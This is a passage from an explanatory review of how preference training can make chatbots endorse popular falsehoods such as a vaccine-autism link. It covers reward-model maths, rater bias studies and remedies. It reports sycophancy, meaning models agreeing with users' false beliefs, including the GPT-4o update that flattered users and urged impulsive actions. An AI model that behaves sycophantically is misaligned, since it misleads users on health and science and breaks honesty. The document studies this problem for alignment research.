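# Reference answers, expert rubrics and written principles for keeping preference-trained AI accurate on publicly contested science

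## How preference training can reward a popular mistake

Companies that build chatbots tune their language models partly through preference training. People called raters compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and a training procedure then makes the model more likely to write answers like those they marked. This is useful because most people find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one. But on questions where many people are mistaken, a rater may mark the mistaken answer as better because it matches what he or she already believes. Enough such choices bias the training labels, an effect we call belief-driven rater pressure. A related problem is sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied belief even when the belief is false.

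Developers and researchers have tried to keep preference training from rewarding popular mistakes by using better instructions for raters, answers and checklists that experts write in advance, and written principles that a second language model applies. How much any of these can help depends on how a model comes to favor those mistakes.

### Contested questions and open ones

A question belongs to contested science when specialists largely agree on the answer but a sizeable part of the public does not accept it. Two examples are whether childhood vaccines cause autism and whether human activity is warming the climate. Questions that specialists have not settled need different treatment. Climate scientists agree that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but they give a range for how much warming a doubling of it would cause. A good answer about the amount of warming includes that range. An answer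 that presents two equal sides on whether carbon dioxide warms the planet at all misrepresents the evidence, even if it sounds fair.

KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, asked 2,480 US adults in May whether the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccines "have been proven to cause autism in children". Four per cent called the claim definitely true, 22% probably true, 39% probably false and 33% definitely false. Two thirds had heard or read it. The figures have hardly changed since June 2023. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025) describes a decades-long consensus among specialists that vaccines do not cause autism. The website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention departed from that consensus in November 2025.

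So 61% of adults chose one of the two "probably" answers, a group that KFF (2026) calls the "malleable middle". The wording matters a little, since a person who suspects a link but thinks it unproven could honestly answer "false". An Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in August 2026 asked whether the vaccines cause autism and offered "not sure" as a reply. IBTimes Australia's *Most Americans Reject Vaccine-Autism Link, New Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 13% said true, 68% false and 19% not sure. In both surveys, a small minority is convinced of a link and a larger group is uncertain. An uncertain rater may well go by tone or apparent confidence when choosing between two answers, so studies of how human raters weigh factual errors are very important to this subject.

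### From paired answers to a trained model

Preference training starts from a model that already writes fluent answers. For each prompt, the developer samples two answers and a rater picks one. Repeating this with many prompts and raters produces a large set of labelled pairs.

Raters cannot read every answer that the model will write during training, so the developer uses the pairs to fit a reward model: a second model that predicts rater judgements and gives any answer a single number, its reward. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It makes the chance that answer A beats answer B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

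P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Turned round, the same equation gives the reward difference that a given split of raters implies:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(P / (1 − P))

An even split gives a difference of zero. If 60% of raters prefer A, the difference is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, and if 90% do, it is about 2.2.

The last step is optimisation. The developer adjusts the language model to earn a high average reward, but subtracts a charge for drifting away from the starting model, because a model that chases reward without any restraint soon writes strange text. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the size of that charge as 1/β, so that a larger β means stronger pressure toward high-reward answers. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard form of preference training.) The problem has an exact solution. For each prompt,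 the ideal trained model gives every answer a probability of

new probability = starting probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Training of this kind invents no new answers. It reweights the ones that the starting model could already give, and it does so exponentially.

### A worked example

Suppose every answer to a question either endorses a false belief or corrects it, and 60% of raters prefer the endorsing answer, so its reward is 0.405 higher. Suppose also that the starting model endorses the belief in 20% of its answers, and that β is 5.

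The starting odds of an endorsing answer are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Training multiplies them by exp(5 × 0.405), or 1.5 to the fifth power, which is about 7.6. The new odds are 1.9, so the new share of endorsing answers is 1.9/2.9, or about 65%.

The trained model therefore endorses the false belief more often than the raters did. Nothing in the objective asks the model to reproduce their 60–40 split. It asks for reward, and the endorsing answer earns more of it every time, by the same modest margin. Here is the same sum for other starting shares and other values of β, with raters still at 60%:

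| Share endorsing before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 65% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.8% | 5% |

The example makes several simplifying assumptions. All answers that endorse the mistake earn one reward and all answers that correct it earn another, so length and style have no effect. The reward model has unlimited data and fits the raters' preferences perfectly, and the optimisation reaches its ideal solution. Rater preference is the only training signal, whereas developers usually combine several, some of which reward accuracy. The value of β is illustrative and does not come from any deployed system.

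The 60% figure would not hold if raters resembled the American adult population and each voted for what he or she believed. KFF found 26% of adults leaning toward calling the autism claim true and 72% toward calling it false, which implies a reward gap of about −1.0. With β at 5, the share of endorsing answers would fall from 20% to roughly 0.2%. Training can still reward a minority belief when raters differ from the public or reward something other than their own belief. In KFF's polling, 57% of parents who had skipped or delayed a recommended childhood vaccine leaned toward the autism claim. So did 35% of adults who use AI tools for health advice at least weekly, compared with 20% of those who never use them. The gap between AI users and non-users held after KFF controlled for age, education, race and party, though a poll cannot establish which way the influence runs. A developer who collects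 ratings from the people who ask the questions could plausibly end up near 60% on some prompts.

### When a tilt among raters reaches the model

Shapira and colleagues study when this happens in general. They use prompts that contain a false stance, either stated ("I believe climate change is a hoax") or implied by the user's framing, and ask whether training raises the share of answers that agree with it. Their central equations hold for any yes-or-no property of an answer, so they also apply when the question is neutral but the raters themselves hold the false belief.

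Preference labels can shift reward between agreement and correction only through mixed pairs, which compare one agreeing answer with one correcting answer. For each mixed pair, we can calculate the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. If the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the average of these log-odds equals the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers. If the fit is imperfect, a large enough average preference for one kind of answer still produces a reward gap in the same direction.

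A simple majority of raters does not guarantee such a gap. Suppose that 19 out of 20 agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and that the twentieth is so crude that it wins once in 10,000 comparisons. Raters then choose agreement in 57% of mixed pairs, yet the average gap is slightly negative, because the Bradley-Terry model gives a huge negative score to an answer that almost always loses. But the average gap predicts the direction of drift only while optimisation is weak. With the same numbers and β at 5, the share of agreeing answers still rises from 20% to about 64%, because exponential weighting favours high-scoring answers and gives almost no weight to very low-scoring ones. Shapira and colleagues prove that drift can reverse in this way as β grows, whether it starts towards agreement or away from it.

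Their formula for the size of the shift includes the product of the starting shares of agreeing and correcting answers. This product is 0.16 when the shares are 20% and 80%, but about 0.01 when they are 1% and 99%. A model that almost never endorses the false belief, whatever the user suggests, therefore gives the optimiser very little to reweight, and they conclude that this effectively eliminates the amplification. However, the table above suggests that sound knowledge in the starting model protects much less against strong pressure than against moderate pressure, since a starting share of 1% becomes only 7% when β is 5 but 37% when β is 10.

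Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for why raters would favour answers that agree with the user. A rater may choose the answer that seems kinder without sharing the user's belief, or may share the belief and choose the answer that supports it. If the second motive is common, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues present this as a conjecture and did not test it.

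Under either explanation, the reward model is working properly, because it predicts what raters choose and raters chose agreement. More labels from the same people would only measure the 0.405 more precisely. Preference training differs in this way from training on tasks with a mechanical check, such as code that must pass a test, where a reward that favours wrong answers points to a faulty check that someone can repair.

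### What the experiments found

The mathematics gives a condition but does not establish how often real reward models meet it. To measure this, Shapira and colleagues took question sets with known answers, including TruthfulQA, which is built around common falsehoods, and added pressure from the user. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer. For example, when asking whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, the user adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In the other version, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the team generated 64 answers under an instruction to side with the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models.

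The agreeing answers earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, though the reward models favoured the correction on most. The rate was similar across the question sets and across three reward models ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, so size alone did not remove the tendency to reward agreement within that range.

In a second test, the team checked whether the measured tilt predicts the effect of optimisation. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. As N grew, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on prompts with a tilt toward agreement and less often on prompts with the opposite tilt. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in how researchers evaluate language models, likewise concludes from the paper that preference training does not make every model more sycophantic,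 because the direction of the change depends on the bias in the comparison data. The team also compared one publicly available model before and after reinforcement learning and found that the later version was more sycophantic.

These are general factual questions, so the results provide little direct evidence about contested science. Some items are not factual, such as a sample prompt that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The authors also acknowledge a confound in the design. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so the agreeing answers may have been warmer or more assured, and part of the measured gap may reflect a preference for that style. The reward models are also much smaller than those that companies use, so the 30–40% is evidence that the tilt is common in open models, but not an estimate for commercial chatbots.

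### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a remedy. They look for the model that stays as close as possible to the ordinary result of preference training while agreeing with false stances no more often than the starting model did. The answer turns out to be a deduction from the reward:

corrected reward = reward − λ × (1 if the answer agrees with the user and the user's stance is false, otherwise 0)

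They give an exact value for λ, which in the worked example equals the reward gap, 0.405. The deduction therefore cancels the raters' tilt, and the share of endorsing answers stays at 20%. The remedy stops training from making the mistake more common, but it doesn't correct mistakes the starting model already made.

The deduction requires somebody to say which beliefs are false. A program that only detects agreement would also penalize the model for agreeing with a user who wrote that vaccines do not cause autism, and training would push the model toward contradicting a correct statement. In the experiments, an answer key identified the false stances. A developer has no such key for live conversations and would have to build one topic by topic, relying on some authority.

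The agreement detector can also make mistakes. Users often imply a stance without stating it, and a soft endorsement can be hard to tell from neutrality, so a model may learn phrasings that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they point to earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who subtracted a similar agreement signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Nobody has yet measured whether the exact penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one would.

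### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of user approval being used in training comes from OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began withdrawing the update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

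OpenAI trains its models on reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers, among others. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and it notes that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. People who press those buttons are rating replies to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement produces the strongest tilt.

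OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and relied on the favourable results. The user trial was unlikely to expose the fault because it measured user approval, which the new signal also rewarded.

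OpenAI's account is limited evidence. The company called its diagnosis an early assessment, made several changes at once, and published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs signal. The account describes harms involving emotions and personal decisions but does not mention vaccines or climate, so it leaves open whether the updated model also endorsed more scientific falsehoods. It does establish that user approval can enter the training of a widely used model and that a large company judged it a likely cause of worse behaviour.

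### Where a correction can enter

A developer can bring better information about what is true into this process in four ways. First, it can screen raters and give them clear instructions and evidence to consult, which may change their votes. If the 60% in the worked example fell below 50%, the same optimisation would drive out the false answer. Second, someone can write or approve a reference answer in advance, so that a judge can compare each candidate with it instead of relying on memory or belief. Third, experts can write a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a judge checks one at a time. The reward then depends on which criteria an answer meets rather than on a prediction of what raters would like. Fourth, the developer can write general principles, often called a constitution, and prompt a language model to apply them as an AI judge in place of human raters. A principle such as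 "prefer the more accurate answer" contains no scientific facts, so the judge has to rely on what it learned in training.

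## Instructions, screening and evidence checks for human raters

Companies and researchers have tried to improve raters' votes through screening, instructions and evidence checks. They have tested these measures mostly on general writing tasks and news articles, although one team tested an evidence check on answers about climate change.

### How OpenAI chose and instructed its raters in 2022

OpenAI described how it chose its raters in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked several model answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI compared their choices with those of its own researchers. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts,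 and the researchers graded these answers from 1 to 7. Lastly, candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and a grade of about 6 on the written answers, but made the final selection by judgement.

The test suited its purpose, which was to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful text. Telling a true answer from a plausible one is a separate skill, and no part of the test was designed to measure knowledge of science or medicine. A candidate who believed that vaccines cause autism could pass, unless the ranking exercise included an answer on that subject.

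OpenAI told raters labeling its training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. It reversed the order for the final evaluations, explaining that it really cared about truthfulness and harmlessness. Putting them first during training would have required difficult decisions, such as when a model should refuse a request, which OpenAI left to later work.

The evaluation instructions define a truthful answer as one that does not promote conspiracy theories and that corrects a false premise instead of hedging. In OpenAI's example, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail. Answering that the reasons are unclear would mislead the user, because she never went to jail. Raters could still favour a slightly less truthful answer if it was much more helpful and did not concern a high-stakes area such as medical advice. Under these rules, raters should prefer an answer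 that corrects a false claim about vaccines and autism. But the reward model learned from rankings made under earlier priorities, so OpenAI did not use its strictest rules about truth in training, only in grading the models.

OpenAI's screened raters, who produced the training labels, agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired from the same suppliers without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so there is no sign that screening made raters more consistent. OpenAI considered both rates high for such a complex task, and they are close to the 73% agreement among researchers in earlier work on text summaries.

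Agreement between raters is also a poor guide to accuracy. If a population splits 60–40 between two answers, two people drawn from it at random will agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If 90% prefer the false answer, two people will agree 82% of the time. A developer who judged raters by agreement would therefore rate the second population higher, although more of its members are wrong. Dismissing raters who disagree with the majority might also remove the few who had noticed the error.

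Polls of the public, such as KFF's polls of American adults, are not a good guide to what raters believe either. Of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a voluntary survey, three quarters were under 35. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%.

### A rule against rating by opinion

Google also employs human raters to evaluate search results, and they must follow its 182-page *General Guidelines* (2025). Google wants medical search results to be "high quality, authoritative, and trustworthy", and it lists harmfully misleading information among the grounds for its lowest page rating. It treats "Your Money or Your Life" topics separately, meaning subjects such as health and finance where bad information can do serious damage. The September 2025 edition made minor clarifications to that category, according to Search Engine Roundtable's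 *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025).

Google also tells raters not to base ratings on their "personal opinions, preferences, religious beliefs, or political views". This rule can restrain raters who recognise that their views are opinions, but it does little about a rater who thinks a link between vaccines and autism is proven, because that rater will sincerely treat the claim as a fact when rating.

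In the same passage, Google asks raters to represent the people of their locale and its cultural standards. For most searches, this is compatible with preferring trustworthy pages. For example, someone in Manchester searching for football does not want results about the American game. On contested science the two aims can conflict, because many local users may hold a mistaken belief. Google's emphasis on authoritative medical information suggests that accuracy should take priority, but the rater still has to recognise which page is misleading.

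A bad rating also affects a model in preference training much more directly than it affects Google's search results. Google uses ratings to measure how well its search systems work, often by having a rater compare the current system's results with those of a proposed change. No single rating moves a page up or down. According to the guidelines, ratings also supply examples of helpful and unhelpful results for improving the system, so raters have some indirect influence.

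Both companies' documents establish what they asked of raters. To learn whether raters can do it, one has to turn to experiments.

### Errors that raters do not see

Telling raters to prefer the accurate answer helps only if they can tell which answer is accurate. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied this on general tasks, namely summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions. One group of crowdworkers scored 900 texts, most of them by language models, from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal to answer.

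The team then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most, while factual mistakes and misstatements of material in the prompt lowered it much less. A reward model fitted to such scores would penalize refusals strongly and inaccuracy only weakly.

Factual errors may have a low weight because raters fail to notice them, or because raters notice them and do not much mind. The regression cannot separate these explanations, partly because the people who marked the errors did not mark them consistently. On an index where 1 means perfect agreement, they reached 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual mistakes, and unreliable marks tend to make a real effect look smaller than it is.

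Other results from the study suggest that failure to notice errors is a large part of the problem. In one check, the team showed workers a text that a model had written for a different prompt. Changing the prompt shown with a text does not change whether its statements are true, but workers reported more factual errors in the mismatched texts. They had probably formed a poor general impression and inferred the errors from it. The workers were not careless, since they gave the mismatched text the lower score more than 97% of the time.

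In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to write either authoritatively or cautiously and hid that instruction from the crowdworkers. The authors checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves, as an approximate standard for comparison. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the authors did, and the gap was larger in assertive texts and smaller in cautious ones. The workers judged cautious texts less accurate than texts in an ordinary tone, although the authors found them more accurate. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

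The paper acknowledges that its checks are not a strictly unbiased standard, and the tasks did not involve popular misbeliefs. Still, the finding about tone is worrying for contested science. An honest answer about vaccine safety mentions rare side effects and the limits of particular studies, while a false answer can be short and sound certain. A rater who doesn't know the subject may well mistake that certainty for expertise.

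Suppose every rater obeys an instruction to put accuracy first, so that everyone who sees an error votes for the correction, while 70% of those who miss it prefer the false answer because it is more assertive. If 15% of raters see the error, the false answer still gets about 60% of the votes (0.85 × 0.7), the split that optimisation turned into a 65% endorsement rate in the earlier worked example. The false answer loses its majority only when more than 29% see the error. At 40%, its share drops to 42%, and the same optimisation would reduce endorsement from 20% to about 5%. Because these figures already assume perfect obedience, a more emphatic instruction would not change them, so the developer has to raise the share of raters who see the error.

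### Searching for evidence before judging

One way to improve raters' judgments is to have them look beyond the text in front of them. Wineburg and McGrew found that journalists habitually search for outside information about an article and its source, whereas college students and even history professors rely more on the page itself and judge less well as a result. Teaching can help, since students searched and reasoned better after two 75-minute sessions.

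*Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) cites this work as background to its own large experiment. The researchers randomly assigned American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to one of three conditions. All workers opened news articles and rated how misleading each one was, from 1 to 7. In the no-research condition, workers only did this rating. In the individual-research condition, they first had to search for evidence for or against the article and paste a link to the best item. In the collective-research condition, they reviewed up to four links that workers in the individual condition had found. These included the most popular choice among liberals, among moderates and among conservatives, so that workers would see evidence picked by people with other political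 views.

The team began with 374 articles, 368 of which were still online when it needed them. About 1,300 workers took part after passing a quiz on the instructions and another on basic political knowledge. For every article in every condition, the team collected 54 ratings, 18 each from liberals, moderates and conservatives.

There is no answer key for how misleading a news article is, so the researchers used four journalists' ratings as their standard. The journalists also had to search for evidence. One journalist's ratings correlated with another's at 0.65, and the average of three correlated with the fourth at 0.73. The researchers could then test how many crowdworkers were needed to predict a journalist's rating as well as other journalists did.

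| | No research | Individual research | Collective research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among individual workers (1 = perfect) | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Correlation between liberal and conservative averages | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Workers needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Workers needed to match three journalists | more than 54 | 15.2 | more than 54 |

Both kinds of research made workers agree more with the journalists and with one another across party lines. The two research conditions were about equally good for a single rater, but individual searching was better for panels of five or more, even though it left workers less consistent with one another. The authors suggest that people who search separately make different mistakes, which cancel out when their ratings are averaged, whereas people who read the same links may make the same mistakes. A developer who collects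 one vote per pair of answers would therefore lose little by supplying links, but one who averages many votes would do better to let raters search for themselves.

The researchers paid each worker $0.50 per article without research and $1 with it. In the table, eight workers without research or four with it match one journalist, and either panel costs $4. (The paper's discussion gives $5.50 for the panel without research, based on eleven workers.) Research helps most at higher standards of accuracy, since without it not even 54 workers matched two journalists.

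The effect of research on partisan disagreement varied with the material. Among articles that Facebook had classified as political, the correlation between average liberal and conservative ratings was 0.69 without research, 0.81 with individual research and 0.79 with collective research. For non-political articles from the same collection, the correlations were 0.90, 0.93 and 0.98 respectively. In a second collection, made up of the most popular stories from several kinds of outlet, research barely changed the correlation, which was 0.83, 0.83 and 0.85.

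Resnick and colleagues interpret the remaining disagreement by dividing each rating into the truth about the article, an offset shared by the rater's group, and individual noise. Averaging removes the noise. After individual research, the average ratings of two randomly chosen panels of 18 workers correlated at 0.94. But those of a panel of 18 liberals and a panel of 18 conservatives correlated at only 0.88, because averaging within a group does not remove the group's offset. A reward model fitted to many votes would also keep such an offset.

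An offset may come from ideology or from one group knowing less about the subject, and the experiment cannot show which caused it or which group was nearer the truth. A group of about four liberals who had searched could match two journalists, while a group of 18 conservatives could not in any condition. The journalists may have been right more often, or they may have shared some of the liberals' bias.

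The experiment has other weaknesses. Of the people assigned to the search task, 28% qualified, compared with about 40% in the other conditions, so some of its advantage may come from more diligent workers. The articles were weeks or months old, which gave fact-checkers time to publish. Facebook funded the study, and Resnick had been a paid consultant to the company. The task also differed from preference training because workers rated single news articles instead of choosing between two chatbot answers.

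Evidence searches might work better for contested science than for breaking news, because researchers have studied the main questions for decades and published a great deal. But a rater can only be as well informed as the pages the search returns. Resnick and colleagues warn that people who spread misinformation could plant supposed evidence once they knew raters were looking for it. Reputable sources can also be wrong. A rater who checked the vaccine claim after November 2025 might have relied on the altered website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and voted for the mistaken answer.

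### AI critiques for raters of climate answers

Searching takes time, and raters may not know what to search for. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information*, Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) had a language model do part of this work. Their study is direct evidence on contested science. For its 300 questions, the team rephrased 100 climate myths listed on the website Skeptical Science, took another 100 from popular Google searches, and had GPT-4 generate the rest from Wikipedia articles.

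The raters had a relevant educational background but were not climate scientists. They completed a short tutorial and had to pass an admission test. Three raters judged each answer on four qualities of presentation (style, clarity, tone and correct language) and four of content (accuracy, specificity, completeness and the treatment of uncertainty). They could briefly consult outside sources, but the team advised against extensive research.

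GPT-4 prepared a critique of each answer. It picked out one to three key claims, named a Wikipedia article likely to cover them, and selected the most relevant paragraphs. Then it wrote a comment on each of the eight qualities. When a comment disputed the answer's content, GPT-4 had to quote the Wikipedia text word for word. Raters saw these comments next to the answer.

To test whether the critiques helped, the authors wrote 30 examples that each contained a particular fault. The majority of three raters detected 60% of the faults without critiques and 77% with them. The difference is about five examples, so the size of the benefit is quite uncertain. Because every example had a real fault, the test didn't measure how often critiques led raters to report faults that weren't there.

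A larger comparison on GPT-4's answers had similar results. Raters who saw critiques reported the most problems, those who had seen critiques only on earlier answers reported fewer, and those who had never seen any reported the fewest. The middle group had perhaps learned what to look for, which would make critiques useful as training even when a developer cannot supply them for every label. However, nobody verified each reported problem, so the longer lists may include false alarms.

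Bulian and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may convince raters of faults that don't exist. They are somewhat reassured that raters gave higher scores when they considered a critique unhelpful, which suggests that they did not follow it blindly. Even so, the label depends on both the rater and GPT-4. If GPT-4 and the Wikipedia article it chose lacked the same information, an unassisted rater with some knowledge of the subject might have done better.

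The study also found a weakness in checking answers claim by claim. Raters judged whether the Wikipedia paragraphs supported each key claim in GPT-4's answers. The degree of support had almost no relation to the accuracy rating (rank correlation 0.03), and some fully supported answers rated very low for completeness. An answer can be true in every sentence and still mislead, for instance by giving the correct number of health problems reported after a vaccination campaign without explaining that such reports do not establish a cause. To catch this, a rater has to know what is missing. General criteria such as "completeness" do not provide that knowledge, though climate rubrics built with authors from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change are meant to.

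Bulian and colleagues varied the critiques but not the raters' education, so their results do not show how much education contributed. They also did not train a model on the assisted ratings, so they did not test whether detecting 17 more faults in every 100 would make a model more accurate.

### When a whole workforce shifts together

Critiques and searches make individual raters more accurate, but a developer also needs to know whether its raters are wrong in the same direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes an audit for one shared bias. It hypothesizes that the strain of spending long periods with distressing material may lead raters to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. The paper notes that its mathematics applies to any systematic shift in preferences, whatever its source, so it also covers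 shifts caused by mistaken scientific beliefs.

The central formula is short:

average preference = p₀ + f × δ

Here p₀ is the share of votes an answer would receive without the bias, f is the fraction of votes the bias affects, and δ is the change in the answer's share of those affected votes. If the bias affects 20% of votes and makes each one 15 percentage points more likely to favour one answer, an even split becomes 53–47. Collecting more votes under the same conditions does not remove this three-point shift.

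Shared working conditions add a second difficulty. Raters with the same employer, region and schedule may react similarly, so that each additional rater adds less new information. With a correlation of 0.1 between members of a group, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The correlation makes any estimate of the raters' bias far less certain than it would be with the same number of independent raters, though it does not increase the average bias. Ordinary quality checks may also miss the problem, because agreement looks normal when everyone's judgments have shifted in the same direction, and a reward model will perform well on new labels from the same workforce.

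The numbers in these examples are illustrative, and the paper contains no measurements of its own. Its evidence that annotation work causes strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where people review violent or abusive material. The authors accept that direct evidence about preference rating is limited. The first of their five predictions is that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing content, which only a company with records on individual raters could test. A planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three published versions of one open model, Tulu 3 8B, to test whether the proposed measures of emotional style are reliable. Even a successful pilot would not show that any rater's condition had influenced any model.

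To audit raters' scientific beliefs, a developer could mix pairs of answers in which one is well established as correct into the ordinary work, and record how the votes vary by supplier, region and date. If workers from one supplier repeatedly chose the answer that blames vaccines for autism, the developer would find the bias before training a reward model on their votes.

### Ignorance, inattention and conviction

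A developer who finds such an offset still needs to know its cause. Raters may choose the same wrong answer because they do not know the right one, because they could have checked but did not, or because they firmly believe the wrong one.

Inattention is the easiest rater problem to fix. Test items catch raters who don't read, and requiring a link makes raters do at least some checking. But Hosking's crowdworkers passed their attention check almost every time and still missed factual errors, so a developer who screens only for attention will keep many careful raters who don't know the subject. Those raters need evidence, critiques or training. Resnick's and Bulian's results suggest that such help can work, at least when someone has made good evidence easy to find.

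Guidelines define what counts as a good answer. A rater who recognises a false claim may still hesitate to vote against a warm and helpful reply, and OpenAI's evaluation instructions resolve that hesitation. Such rules help only raters who have already noticed the error, so they work best with an evidence check.

Conviction sets a limit on all of this. Return to the earlier arithmetic, in which 70% of raters who miss the error prefer the false answer, and add a group who will vote for it whatever they read. The false answer's share of the votes becomes

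c + (1 − c − d) × 0.7

where c is the fraction of convinced raters and d the fraction who see the error and vote against it. Let c be 4%, the proportion of American adults who told KFF that the autism claim was definitely true. If 20% of raters see the error, the false answer wins 57% of the votes. If evidence raises that figure to 60%, its share falls to 29%. Most people in KFF's poll were uncertain, so with raters like them a developer could gain a great deal from better information. But if 55% of raters were convinced, the false answer would keep at least 55% of the votes no matter how well informed the others became.

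It is hard to tell from the experiments how often raters vote wrongly out of conviction. In Resnick's study, liberals and conservatives moved closer together on political articles after consulting evidence, so some of their disagreement must have come from a lack of information or care, unless the harder qualification test explains the change. The remaining disagreement could reflect conviction or ignorance that one search did not correct.

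To screen out raters with firm mistaken beliefs, a developer could add questions about vaccines, climate and genetically modified food to the admission test and reject people who answer them wrongly. The test would need questions on every contested subject, because someone who answers correctly about vaccines may not be qualified to judge claims about climate. Candidates who wanted the work could also give the expected answers and later vote as they pleased, although hidden test pairs would catch some of them. Most importantly, the developer would have to decide in advance which answers are correct. It could instead give those answers to every rater, or to a model that does the judging, and depend much less on their own beliefs.

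## Judging answers against a reference answer

Once a developer has settled on the correct answer to a question, it can use this reference answer in training in several ways. The simplest is to show it to human raters, who then only have to notice which of two answers departs from it. The developer can also put it in an AI judge's prompt, give it to the reward model along with the answer to be scored, or train the language model to imitate it. The choice determines how much the raters' own beliefs still matter and how far a mistake in the reference will spread.

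In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had analysts with finance degrees grade 1,200 answers by six language models, mostly to questions about business and finance. The analysts compared each answer with a reference written or corrected by hand, and they could consult any outside source except a chatbot. They had to mark an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong. All three analysts gave the same label in only 54% of cases, and in another 33% one of them differed. So even trained people grading questions with definite answers can disagree when they have a reference. No group worked without references, so we can't tell from this study how much the references helped.

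An uninformed rater can learn what is true from a reference answer, but a rater who firmly believes that vaccines cause autism may think the reference is wrong. The other methods reduce or remove that rater's influence.

### Facts for the reward model

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, gave reference material to a reward model. They wanted to stop their language model, which answers questions about pictures, from describing things that aren't in them. They collected 10,000 comparisons from crowdworkers, whom they told to choose the answer with fewer inventions and to consider helpfulness only if neither answer invented anything.

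The reward model fitted to these comparisons often missed made-up details because it started from the same kind of model that produced them. In training, the language model could therefore earn a high reward with long answers that were partly made up. Sun and colleagues responded by giving the reward model facts about each picture, either five captions or three short explanations of the correct answer. It had these facts both when it learned from the crowdworkers' choices and when it scored new answers. If a user asks about the person riding a motorcycle and nobody is on it, a caption can show that an answer describing the rider is false.

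Ordinary preference training raised the model's score on a general test of conversations about pictures from 86.3 to 93.4, but left its score at 1.8 on 96 questions designed to make it invent details, where higher is better. The augmented method scored 94.1 and 2.1 on the two tests. Some of that improvement may have another cause, because the augmented method also penalized long answers and wrong answers to questions with a fixed answer key. Sun and colleagues note that short or evasive answers can do well on the 96 questions, so the length penalty alone could have raised that score.

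A more basic obstacle to using this method on contested science is that the augmented reward model still learns to predict what raters choose. Sun's crowdworkers wanted accurate descriptions, so the captions helped the reward model identify the answers they would prefer. If most raters preferred answers that blame vaccines for autism, a reward model given a correct summary of the evidence could learn that raters tend to choose answers contradicting the summary. The summary would then help it reward false answers more reliably.

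### RefEval and RefMatch

An AI judge that follows its prompt does not have to learn from raters' votes on the topic. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how to write that prompt. Their judge reads an instruction, two candidate answers and a reference answer, and picks the better candidate.

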